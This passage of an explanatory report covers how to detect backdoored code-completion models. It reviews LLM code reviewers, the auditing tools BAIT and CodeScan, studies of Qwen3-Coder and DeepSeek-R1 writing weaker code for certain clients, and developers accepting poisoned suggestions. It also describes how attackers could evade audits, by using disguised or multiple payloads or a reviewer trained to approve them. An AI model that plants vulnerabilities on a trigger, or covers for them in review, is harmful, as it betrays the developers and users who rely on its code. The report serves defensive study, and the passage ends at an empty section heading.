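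A finding counted only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the explanations, although it was also one of the reviewers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged Opus 5.5's 265 reviews instead, only seven verdicts changed.

| Reviewer | Recall | Findings per change | Cost per change | Minutes per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 3.1 | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 3.1 | $0.60 | 3.3 |
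| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 3.6 | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 2.6 | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 2.2 | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 1.6 | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 2.2 | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The differences among the top four are too small to rank them. Their recall is impressive, given that human reviewers had approved the changes and the projects had up to millions of lines of code. The times and prices are better suited to scanning pull requests than to scanning code in an editor.

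The agents rarely overlooked the relevant file, partly because the change almost always pointed to it. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained the problem wrongly. In one change to curl, a program for transferring data, a request kept a pointer to memory that the program would later free. All eight agents commented on the file, but four described a memory leak and the three GPT agents described a logic error.

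Recall also fell when the cause spanned more files, from 69.6% for one file to 38.5% for five or more. Averaged across the agents, recall was 73.1% for memory errors and 51.5% for logic errors. The lower recall for logic errors suggests that agents may also miss payloads such as the flawed redirect check, in which each operation is ordinary but the reasoning is wrong. However, all 265 vulnerabilities were accidental and undisguised, and all were in C, C++ or Rust. A short Python payload that is visible in the completion should be easier to diagnose than most of these.

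Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* that a reviewer can correctly block a pull request for the wrong reason. They ran CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 12 pull requests with previously unknown vulnerabilities. It blocked ten, but it identified the actual vulnerability and supported the finding with evidence from the code in only four. One pull request let a user supply an identifier that gave access to other people's projects. CodeRabbit blocked it over a different issue, the way the page displayed secrets.

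Chen and colleagues' own reviewing tool first proposes a specific vulnerability, then searches the repository for evidence that each part of the explanation is true. It also blocked ten of the 12, each time with a correct, supported diagnosis. The comparison favours their tool because it had found the 12 vulnerabilities itself. The gap between how often CodeRabbit blocked a vulnerability and how often it diagnosed one correctly doesn't depend on this comparison.

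The harm from a wrong diagnosis depends on how the finding is used. If the tool discards the flagged completion, the payload is removed even if the diagnosis is wrong. If the tool sends the finding to a coding agent for repair, the agent may fix the wrong problem and leave the payload in place. A developer who sees that the explanation is wrong may also dismiss the alert and accept the code.

Tools built specifically for security review don't reliably do better. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 sol inside OpenAI's Codex Security and found that recall fell by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the tool more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised the recall of Claude Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points on the changes it completed, but at about ten times the typical cost and with an average of 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5.

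The study included a repaired version of each change, and the eight agents still reported at least one problem in 60% to 97% of these. Some of those reports may be correct, because a repaired change can contain other flaws, and the study did not measure a false positive rate. A team that blocked every change with a finding would still have stopped most of the repaired ones. Blocking only severe findings would stop fewer, but Yang and colleagues did not test how many real vulnerabilities that would let through.

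Text inside the code can also sway a reviewer, so Chen and colleagues treat comments, documentation and tests as claims to check against the program itself.

### Do different reviewers miss different things?

The models tend to miss the same vulnerabilities, which limits how much a second reviewer helps. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 all missed the same 27 of the 265 vulnerabilities. If their mistakes were independent, multiplying their miss rates (0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253) shows that all three would miss about 1.3%, or three or four vulnerabilities. All eight reviewers missed the same 23, but the expected number would be less than one if their mistakes were independent.

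Some vulnerabilities may be hard for any reviewer to detect. Yang and colleagues also mention shared training data, errors by the judge and scoring criteria that were difficult to satisfy. Their results can't separate these explanations. In any case, multiplying the miss rates of several reviewers would greatly overstate their combined protection.

Two models from the same developer can overlap even more in which vulnerabilities they miss. GPT-5.6 sol found only four of the 63 vulnerabilities that GPT-6 sol missed. It would have found about 35 if the two models' mistakes had been independent. Some of this overlap is unsurprising because GPT-5.6 sol is the weaker model. Models from other companies found more of what a model had missed. Of the 58 vulnerabilities that Grok 4.6 missed, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 together found 31. But Claude Opus 5.5, from a fourth company, found only three of the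 remaining 27.

Changing the method can help even if the model stays the same. On the 260 changes that Defending Code completed, it found 31 of the 68 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 5.5 had missed in an ordinary review. The ordinary review found 11 that Defending Code missed. Part of the gain probably came from reporting more possible problems, which leaves more reports to check.

A review is least independent when a model checks its own output, because the model may lack the same knowledge when reviewing the code as it did when writing it. Firouzi and Ghafari found that many of the GPT-4o samples they examined were still vulnerable after the model had revised them, although this result does not show how many flaws the revision removed.

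Self-review is less likely to work if the model has a backdoor. The reviewer usually needs the surrounding code to judge a completion, and that code may contain the trigger. An attacker whose training examples make the model write a payload could add others that make it approve the payload. With the formatting backdoor of Tran and colleagues, for instance, reviewing the original file would expose the same model to the trigger again. Reformatting the file first would remove that trigger, but not one made of particular words or code.

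A separate reviewer model can also have the completion model's backdoor. Many products are built on a few open models, so a completion model and a reviewer with different names may both be based on the same tampered download. Poisoned files in popular public repositories could also affect several companies' models, even if they made up only a small share of each training set.

None of these studies tested a poisoned reviewer, so the size of the risk is unknown. A sensible precaution is to use a reviewer with a different base model from the one that wrote the code, preferably from a different developer. A team can also insert known payloads into copies of its own files, keeping their usual formatting and libraries, and check that the reviewer reports them. The test should include the same files without the payloads, because a reviewer that flags both versions has not recognized the payload.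 This test cannot rule out a backdoor in the reviewer, but it would expose one whose trigger appears in the team's everyday code and whose payload is among those tested.

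## Does a flagged completion show that the model is poisoned?

A correct alert shows that a piece of code is vulnerable. A single alert is almost no evidence about whether somebody poisoned the model that wrote the code, because unpoisoned models also write insecure code. A developer has to fix the vulnerability in either case, but whoever decides whether to keep using the model and recheck everything it has already written needs to know if it was poisoned.

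### How often clean models write insecure code

The security company Veracode tests models on 80 programming tasks in which security matters. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, the average pass rate across more than 100 models is 56%, so models wrote insecure code for nearly half of the tasks. Six of the 11 newly tested models scored between 50% and 53%. The best of the 11, GPT-5.5, scored 68%, slightly below the 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 in October 2025 (Veracode, 2025). Claude and GPT-6 lead a newer ranking covered in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

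Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter But Not Safer* (2026) explains that the 44% failure rate applies to tasks without security guidance. Everyday completions should fail much less often, since many only finish a loop or fill in a variable name. Rates also vary with the model and the test. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* reports that four models wrote vulnerable code between 16% and 51% of the time on another set of tasks in 2025. The rate for the clean model that Tran and colleagues used for comparison ranged from 0% to 29.3%, depending on the weakness and the files.

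### What one alert is worth

Suppose that a model has a backdoor and that 1 completion in 10,000 carries the payload. Another 5% of completions contain ordinary vulnerabilities, and the scanner's recall is 90% for both kinds. A million completions would then produce these correct alerts:

| | Completions | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Planted payload | 100 | 90 |
| Ordinary vulnerability | 50,000 | 45,000 |

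Only 90 of the 45,090 correct alerts, about 0.2%, come from the backdoor. A scanner with better recall would not change this share if the improvement were equal for planted and ordinary vulnerabilities. Including false alarms would lower the share to about 0.15% of all alerts, assuming the 1.4% false positive rate from the earlier CodeShield example.

This example assumes that the model is backdoored, which a team would not know. By Bayes' theorem, an alert multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the probability of an alert from a backdoored model divided by the probability of one from a clean model. Leaving out false alarms, that is:

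(0.9 × 0.0501) / (0.9 × 0.05) = 1.002

If the team had thought the chance that the model was backdoored was 1 in 1,000, the team should now think it is about 1 in 998.

Before Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned the CodeGen model, it sometimes wrote code with path traversal vulnerabilities but never the direct Jinja2 call, so an alert for that call would have been much stronger evidence of tampering than an alert for path traversal.

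### What many alerts can show together

Suppose the 100 payloads in the example are all direct Jinja2 calls, and a clean model would have written 10 such calls in the same million completions. The backdoor then raises the total number of correct alerts from about 45,000 to 45,090. Nobody would notice that increase, because chance typically moves a total of that size by about 200. But alerts for direct Jinja2 calls rise from 9 to 99, and chance typically moves a count of 9 by only about 3.

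A team can find such increases by grouping its alerts by weakness, by the structure of the flagged code and by the context in the prompt. One warning sign is the same insecure structure recurring across different users' unrelated projects. Another is a weakness appearing much more often when the prompt contains a particular library, phrase or layout, as with the backdoor that Tran and colleagues tied to the Yapf formatter.

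Both patterns can occur without poisoning. A completion model tends to imitate the surrounding code, so it can repeat the same bad line hundreds of times in one carelessly written project. Counting affected projects instead of flagged completions reduces this problem. Clean models also learn insecure habits from tutorials and example code. Yan and colleagues attribute one such habit, opening a server to connections on every network interface, to this kind of training data.

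Searching through many groups also produces coincidences. A team that tracks 50 weaknesses in 100 contexts makes 5,000 comparisons. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about five will look suspicious by chance. The team can test a suspicious result by giving the model new prompts with and without the suspected trigger and leaving everything else unchanged.

Pooling alerts works poorly against a backdoor aimed at one company or a rare context, because there may be too few to form a pattern. It also requires a central record of prompts and completions, which may contain private code.

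### BAIT: finding a payload without its trigger

A team can also audit the model directly, instead of waiting for alerts to accumulate, by sampling many completions and looking for poisoned behaviour. But the tester has to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so training on a payload teaches the model not only to link the trigger to the payload but also which token follows which within the payload. If the tester supplies the payload's first token, a backdoored model is likely to write the rest even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues proved this under certain assumptions about the training.

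BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible first token of the backdoor's output. It adds the token to 20 harmless prompts and measures whether the model continues the same way each time. In the paper's example, the prompts ask about national parks, a simple meal and the news. After the word "Click", a clean model continues differently for each prompt, while a backdoored model gives the same malicious link every time.

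This search over first tokens is far smaller than one for the whole payload, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 first tokens but 32,000⁷ sequences of seven. Across 153 language models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, meaning it ranked a random backdoored model above a random clean one about 98% of the time. These tests mainly covered backdoors that produce the same text whatever the prompt.

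Poisoned code often varies more than that. In the Flask example, one completion might open `index.html` and another `order.html`, but both then make the same direct call to Jinja2. BAIT may miss the vulnerability because the tokens differ. Harmless code can also be repetitive. For instance, a clean model may list the months of the year after the variable name `month` for every prompt, and BAIT can mistake that list for a payload.

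### CodeScan: comparing structure instead of tokens

CodeScan, the auditing tool by Yan and colleagues, also tries possible first tokens, but it compares the structure of the completions and then checks whether the shared structure is insecure. A scan for one weakness works as follows:

1. The tester collects 20 clean prompts that normally lead to secure code. For the Flask weakness, these are real files cut off just before the call to `render_template()`.
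2. CodeScan adds a candidate first token to each prompt and has the model write up to 60 more tokens.
3. It removes comments and blank lines, then converts each line of each completion into a syntax tree. It replaces variable names, constants and function arguments with placeholders, so lines with the same structure match.
4. It compares the completions line by line and looks for a structure that many of them share.
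5. It restores the details by majority vote. For example, if most of the matching completions turn off the certificate check, the recovered code does too.
6. It asks a language model, GPT-5 mini in the main tests, whether the recovered code contains the weakness. If so, CodeScan flags the model as poisoned. If not, it tries the next token.

The fourth step needs a rule for how much agreement is enough. At each line, CodeScan groups the completions by structure. If the largest group has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next, CodeScan follows that group alone. Otherwise it calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the completions are spread:

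*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of completions in group *i*. With *K* groups, the entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ *K*, when all groups are the same size. If the entropy is above 85% of this maximum, CodeScan stops and keeps the lines that have matched so far as a possible payload. Otherwise, it follows the two largest groups separately.

Suppose 20 completions split into groups of 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The largest group is three times the size of the next, so CodeScan follows it. With groups of 9, 8, 1, 1 and 1, neither of the two largest dominates, but the entropy is 1.70 out of a possible 2.32, or 73%, so CodeScan follows both. If all 20 completions differ in their first line, they have no shared structure, and CodeScan moves on to the next token.

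### Results on 117 models

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. The main test used 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with about 7 billion parameters each, which they had fine-tuned from CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. Each poisoned model in this test had learned one of three weaknesses: the direct Jinja2 call, a disabled certificate check or a server open on every network interface. The other six models were all poisoned and had 14 to 34 billion parameters. CodeScan detected all six.

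The table compares CodeScan with three alternatives: BAIT, BAIT with GPT-5 mini checking its findings, and GPT-5 mini reviewing the completions without comparing syntax trees. The second column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Payload correctly recovered (of 84 poisoned models) | Clean models flagged (of 27) | Average time on poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 (7.41%) | 58 minutes |
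| GPT-5 mini alone | 77 | 3 (11.11%) | 2.9 hours |
| BAIT | 8 | 19 (70.37%) | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with GPT-5 mini | 18 | 0 | 5.3 hours |

CodeScan's published recall is 100% because it flagged all 84 poisoned models. For three of them, the code it recovered was not the planted payload, and the paper counts these as false positives instead of misses.

GPT-5 mini did nearly as well without the syntax trees, which means much of CodeScan's accuracy comes from GPT-5 mini's review. Comparing structures mainly saves time and money, because GPT-5 mini then reads only a few recurring pieces of code. The comparison also favored the other three methods. If one of them had not tried the payload's true first token within six hours, the researchers supplied it, but they gave CodeScan no such help.

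When given the true first token at the start, BAIT recovered the payload from only 36 of the 84 poisoned models, while CodeScan recovered it from 82. Running out of time therefore does not fully explain BAIT's failures on code.

The false positive rate is much less certain than the recall. Two false alarms among 27 clean models give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 24%. The clean models were also quite similar, because the same team fine-tuned them from three base models. Other companies' models may write insecure code in ways that these 27 did not.

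Even a false-positive rate of 7.41% would be high for routine screening. If 1 model in 1,000 were poisoned, scanning 1,000 models would flag the poisoned one and about 74 clean ones. But CodeScan also returns the suspicious code, so a person can examine it and test the model further.

The tester has to name each weakness in advance and find suitable prompts for it, so CodeScan can't discover a kind of payload that nobody thought to look for. Each added weakness requires another scan, which can be slow, and brings another chance of a false alarm. When Yan and colleagues planted all three payloads in one model, CodeScan found the first in about three minutes, but the separate scans for the other two took 3.7 and 5.4 hours. CodeScan stops early when it finds a payload, so clean models take the longest to scan. In these tests, a clean result could simply mean that CodeScan had found nothing within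 six hours.

### Attackers who expect an audit

An attacker who knows about CodeScan might use less poison, hoping to make the payload harder to recover while keeping the backdoor effective. Yan and colleagues tested this on CodeLlama with the Jinja2 payload, using poisoning rates from about 0.2% to 5%. CodeScan could recover the payload even when the attack rarely worked, and no rate produced a reliable attack that escaped it. The researchers supplied the true first token, so the test measured whether the payload was recoverable, not whether a full scan would have reached it in time.

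Using several payloads was more effective at evading detection. Yan and colleagues trained one model on three differently written versions of the Jinja2 payload, all with the same trigger. CodeScan found the first in under three minutes and the second in about ten, but missed the third. The mixture also weakened the attack. When the trigger was present, the first version appeared within five completions for eight prompts, while the second and third versions each did so for only two prompts.

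CodeScan would still have flagged this model, since finding one payload is enough. The missed version matters more if the team keeps using the model and relies on custom rules for the recovered payloads.

The reviewer also limits the audit. CodeScan recovered the right structure for the payload that GPT-5 had disguised once the researchers supplied the first token, but GPT-5 mini, the reviewer, could not reliably recognize it as the planted vulnerability, so a person had to inspect the result.

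### Qwen3-Coder and the US contractor

In October 2026, Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers repeatedly asked the 30-billion-parameter version of the model to build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a private secret. They changed only the phrase in the prompt that named the client.

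The model built 190 apps for each of three clients: the US contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. As a neutral comparison, it built 190 for a football fan club and 190 with no client named. The researchers then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. They counted an app as exploitable if at least one attack worked. A successful attack is stronger evidence than a scanner's alert because it shows that someone could use the flaw.

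The table gives the three main results. The rates come from *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), which draws on the appendix to Hirundo's study.

| Comparison | Problem | First client | Second client | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese contractors | Exploitable app | 70% | 59% | 19% |
| Hong Kong group and neutral | Any user can read everyone's secrets | Nearly half | About a third | 28% |
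| US contractor and neutral, with an instruction to write secure code | Exploitable app | 74% | 59% | 27% |

According to Hirundo's tests, chance was unlikely to explain any of the three gaps. A rough check of the first, assuming all 190 apps in each group counted, suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 40 comparisons. That is reasonable evidence for a single planned comparison, but less convincing for one picked from several. The study also covered only one model and one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap in a sample of 11. Nobody had published an independent replication by 1 November.

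Hirundo also retrained the model to remove its political alignment, after which none of the three gaps was statistically significant. This does not show that anyone planted the behaviour, and the appendix states that the experiment cannot establish intent. Luria presents the result as proof that the vulnerability is in the model's weights, but when a team runs a model on its own computers with no outside filter, everything the model writes depends on its weights, including any accidental biases. Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result because it fixes models for organizations that use them.

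An earlier study, Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, found a much larger effect. The vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder's code rose by 130% when the prompt named a US federal agency as the client. The score rose by 20% and 5% for two other Chinese models, did not change for a third, and fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but, because of refusals, scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. That averages fewer than eight scored runs for each combination of the five models and 27 prompt variations, so individual figures could be far off.

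### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese reasoning model. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the client, including one with no added detail, and sent each combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. It ran the downloaded model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not have affected the results.

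In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no extra words were added to the prompt. The rate was 27.2% when the prompt described the client as an industrial control system based in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

Lawfare suspects that CrowdStrike selected especially bad results, since the 27.2% figure comes from one very specific scenario. CrowdStrike collected 250 responses for each description of a client. If the 19% baseline also came from 250 responses, we would expect one or two of the other 120 descriptions to show an increase this large by chance. The broader pattern across several sensitive topics is harder to dismiss, but CrowdStrike does not give the rate for each topic.

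The measurement is also less direct than Hirundo's, because a language model judged the code. Its verdicts on whether code was vulnerable matched a human reviewer's in 91% of 85 sampled responses. Its errors could create a gap between clients if a sensitive name in the code affected its verdicts, but not if the errors were equally common for every client.

A high rate of insecure code is poor evidence of tampering, as the comparison between models shows. Even with the Tibet prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time, while a Western model with 70 billion parameters did so 51% of the time without any sensitive words in the prompt.

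### Explanations other than deliberate poisoning

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write insecure code. CrowdStrike instead suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour has harmful effects elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values". Training DeepSeek's model to follow these rules may have given it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which then affected its code.

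Conflicting instructions could also lower the quality of the code. Booz Allen reports that a rule against helping with military systems appeared in the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5's reasoning about a request, but the model wrote the code anyway. The code imported six software packages that did not exist, and Semgrep raised more alerts on it than on any of the model's other answers to provocative prompts. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the code in detail.

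The type of client may matter more than its country. A model might write a more elaborate app for a defence contractor than for a fan club, leaving more room for mistakes. Hirundo's retrained model still showed one significant gap between the US contractor and the neutral clients, which Hirundo attributes to the type of organization. But the type of organization does not explain the original gap between the US and Chinese contractors.

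Several tests could help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Chance or selection | The gap disappears when other researchers choose the tasks and comparisons in advance |
| Type of client | Similar organizations in other countries produce the same gap |
| Side effect of political training | The gap appears after that stage of training, along with refusals and a general drop in quality |
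| Planted backdoor | One insecure structure appears far more often with a particular trigger, and the training data contains matching examples |

The published examples look more like a general drop in quality than a planted payload. In one of CrowdStrike's tests, the code for a financial institution in Tibet contained hardcoded secrets, read user input unsafely, and was not valid PHP. An attacker would gain little from code that does not run. The increases are also much smaller than most of those that Tran and colleagues produced with deliberate backdoors. But an attacker could accept a weak effect because it is easier to deny, so small increases do not rule out a backdoor.

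Extracting poisoned training examples from the model would provide much stronger evidence. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that poisoned models memorize such examples and that testers can often extract them in full, including the trigger and the intended output. If testers extracted examples from Qwen3-Coder or DeepSeek-R1 that paired a client's name with the same insecure code, accidental bias would be a much less plausible explanation. They would still need other records to learn who added the examples to the training data and whether the model's maker knew.

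## How do scanners, tests and human review work together?

A scanner can block a completion or attach a warning, but a person usually decides whether the code stays. In two experiments, researchers gave programmers an assistant without telling them it was poisoned, and most kept insecure code it suggested.

### Developers with a poisoned assistant

Yan and colleagues tested the disguised payloads from CodeBreaker, their 2024 attack, on ten programmers with an average of 5.7 years' experience. Each participant used a poisoned model to finish a Flask page that displays data from another server, then used a clean model to write a small chat server. The poisoned model's suggestion contained both flaws from the earlier Flask example: the direct Jinja2 call and the disabled certificate check.

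Nine of the ten participants accepted at least one of the two payloads. The tenth, who was dissatisfied with AI-written code in general, edited the suggestion but left the vulnerability in. All four participants without security experience accepted a payload, as did five of the six with it. Because only one person declined, the difference between the groups could not have been statistically significant, whichever group that person was in. The study shows that experienced programmers can miss a disguised payload, but it is too small to show whether security experience helps.

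*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 30 professional developers from three companies. Ten used a completion tool that suggested the next piece of code, ten used a tool that wrote whole snippets from a description, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran on the same poisoned version of CodeGen. The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, query a database, and look up a domain name by running a system command.

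The table shows the share of developers whose finished code had each flaw. The figures in brackets count only those who took the flaw from a poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | Completion tool | Whole-snippet tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) | 44% |
| ECB encryption | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) | 90% |
| OS command injection | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) | 20% |

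Poisoning made the most difference where developers would otherwise have copied a safe example. Most developers without a tool found web pages or documentation that recommended a secure encryption mode. For the database query, nearly everyone wrote code that was vulnerable to injection, with or without a tool.

The completion group was partly protected, but mostly by luck. Its members tended to search the web first and paste in a complete example, which never triggered the tool's suggestions. One developer had chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB, an insecure mode, while fixing an unrelated error. Current completion tools can write an entire function, so their users may now behave more like the whole-snippet group.

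Twelve of the 30 developers worked in cybersecurity, but they did no better overall than the others. Among the developers who used the completion tool, three of the four security experts used ECB, compared with none of the six others. Most of the experts knew about the weaknesses but said they had focused on getting the code to work in the time available. One expert tried to prevent command injection by rejecting two special characters. Oh and colleagues counted that code as secure, but attackers can inject shell commands using other characters too, so the 70% in the table is probably an underestimate.

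The tasks were artificial, and the researchers did not mention security beforehand. But telling people that security matters may not be enough. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) gave 44 professional developers tasks with and without GitHub Copilot and told them their code would be evaluated for security. Nobody produced a fully secure solution in either condition. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which observed 15 professional engineers, found that assistants tend to write plausible code with incomplete security unless somebody asks for more. Neither study used a poisoned assistant.

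All four studies looked at the person writing the code. A colleague who later reviews the change with an alert naming the line and the weakness has an easier job, but none of the studies measured how much easier.

### Running the code

In the study by Oh and colleagues, every program that the developers finished worked correctly. Most code from poisoned models also works. Yan and colleagues found that between 85% and 98% of the Jinja2 payloads their models generated were fully functional, depending on the disguise. Ordinary tests check that a program does its job, so they will miss most planted vulnerabilities.

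A security test instead checks that the program withstands an attack. For the Flask page, the test would submit a name containing HTML and check that the page displays it as plain text. Rewriting the Jinja2 call does not help the attacker, because the test examines the page rather than the code.

Fuzzing runs a program on many random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes or other signs of trouble. It requires less knowledge of the weakness than writing a security test does, but it can only detect problems that produce a sign it checks for. The team can also ask another model to write the same code, then compare the two versions.

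| Payload | Security test | Fuzzing | Comparison with another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Jinja2 call | Exposes it by submitting HTML | Only if the fuzzer checks pages for unescaped HTML | Likely to expose it, since clean models rarely write it |
| Disabled certificate check | Exposes it if a test server presents an invalid certificate | No | Likely to expose it |
| ECB encryption | Exposes it by encrypting repeated data and looking for repeated output | Only with the same check | Exposes it if the other model picks a different mode |
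| SQL injection | Exposes it by submitting text that would change the query | Often, because stray quotation marks can cause database errors | Unreliable, since clean models also write it |
| Flawed redirect check | Only if the tester thinks of the right kind of address | Unlikely, since random addresses seldom contain the trusted site's name | Unreliable, since clean models make similar mistakes |

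These entries follow from how each payload behaves. None of the poisoning studies described so far measured how often security tests or fuzzing would catch planted vulnerabilities.

The test setup can also hide a payload. Developers often replace outside services with stand-ins during testing, so a disabled certificate check has no effect until the program is in use. The SQL payload with quotation marks around its placeholder is dangerous only on some database systems, so the test has to use the same system as the finished product. If the poisoned model also writes the tests, it may leave out the one that would fail.

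The closest evidence on fuzzing comes from unpoisoned programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Forty-eight versions passed a screen of 200 random tests. When run on a million random inputs, these versions failed an average of 387 times each. A program with that failure rate would pass a 200-test screen about 93% of the time, so a short test run is likely to miss faults this rare.

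Ron and colleagues could recognize a wrong answer because they had a reference program to compare it with. A team testing a new web page usually has no such reference. A planted vulnerability may also depend on an input so specific that random testing never produces it.

### Comparing two models

A comparison of two models' completions has to focus on choices that affect security, such as the template function, the certificate setting or the encryption mode. Comparing the full text is not very useful, because two unpoisoned models will often write the same function differently.

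Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, make the comparison while the model is writing:

1. The suspect model proposes the next four tokens.
2. A second model, called the reference, calculates how likely it would have been to write each of them.
3. For each token, the software divides the suspect model's probability by the reference's.
4. If the result is 20 or more, the software discards that token and any after it, and the reference chooses a replacement. The suspect model then continues from there.

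Suppose the suspect model gives a token in the direct Jinja2 call a probability of 90%, and the reference model gives it 3%. The ratio is 30, so the software replaces the token. If the reference model gives it 6%, the ratio is 15 and the token stays. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the method can never flag a token to which the reference model gives more than a 5% chance. It is therefore best suited to payloads that clean models almost never write. It would probably miss code that opens a server on every network interface, because clean models often write that.

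Against a backdoor that injects code into a model's answers, the method reduced the attack success rate from 45% of prompts to zero. Across all five backdoors that Li and colleagues tested, the rate fell to 3% or less. Generating text took 1.3 times as long on average, and the reference model replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on harmless prompts. However, the tests used small chat models, and the method requires access to both models' probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

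The reference model must also be free of the same attacker's poison. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing defences, warns that a defender cannot assume access to a clean reference. Li and colleagues' method does not need a completely clean one, since it still worked when the reference contained a different attacker's backdoor. But if both models learned from the same poisoned repository, both could give the payload a high probability, and the ratio would then look normal.

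A team can also run both models' programs on the same inputs and compare the results. If only one version of the Flask page escapes HTML, the pages will differ when a test submits HTML. The comparison works regardless of how either program is written, but it would not reveal ECB, because secure encryption normally gives different output on every run, so a mismatch would not indicate a flaw.

Clean models share many ordinary mistakes, which limits what this comparison can find. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less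 than 30% of the expected improvement.

Ron and colleagues also found shared faults. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. These faults came mostly from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting in groups of three still reduced failures to an average of 131 per million inputs, about a third of the average for single programs.

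These results apply more to accidental vulnerabilities than to planted ones. A backdoor in one model doesn't make an unrelated model more likely to produce the same vulnerability, so comparing the two models' code could catch planted payloads better than ordinary bugs.

### What two checks miss together

Suppose a static analyzer misses 20% of vulnerable completions and an LLM reviewer misses 10%. The share that gets past both is:

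P(both miss) = P(analyzer misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the analyzer missed)

If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses the usual 10% of the 20% that the analyzer let through, so together they miss 2%. But if the analyzer also misses everything the reviewer misses, together they miss 10%, and the analyzer has added nothing. The reviewer's average accuracy doesn't show which case applies, so the team has to measure the reviewer's accuracy on code that got past the analyzer.

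Disguised payloads push the result towards 10%. The following example keeps the overall miss rates at 20% and 10%, but one payload in ten is disguised. The two checks make independent errors within the disguised group and within the undisguised group.

| | Share of payloads | Analyzer misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 12% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Disguised | 10% | 92% | 82% | 75.4% |
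| All | 100% | 20% | 10% | 7.8% |

The combined miss rate is almost four times the 2% you get by multiplying the two checks' separate miss rates, because nearly all the payloads that both checks miss are disguised. An attacker who used only disguised payloads would get three-quarters of them past both checks.

Payloads that attackers select to pass one detector can also pass others, and this applies to LLM reviewers as well as static analyzers. When Yan and colleagues disguised 30 vulnerabilities to evade GPT-4, Llama 3 missed 29 of them and Gemini Advanced missed 25. All three are old models, but current ones can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link between the models, gave the same wrong answer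 to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Two checks work best together when a change that fools one does not affect the other. Newer reviewers come closer to this than the one in the example. GPT-5 mini recognized about 95% of the disguised samples described earlier. If the reviewer in the table missed only 5% of disguised payloads, the two checks together would miss about 4.6% of them instead of 75%. Security tests should improve detection further because they do not depend on how the code is written.

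### The price in false alarms

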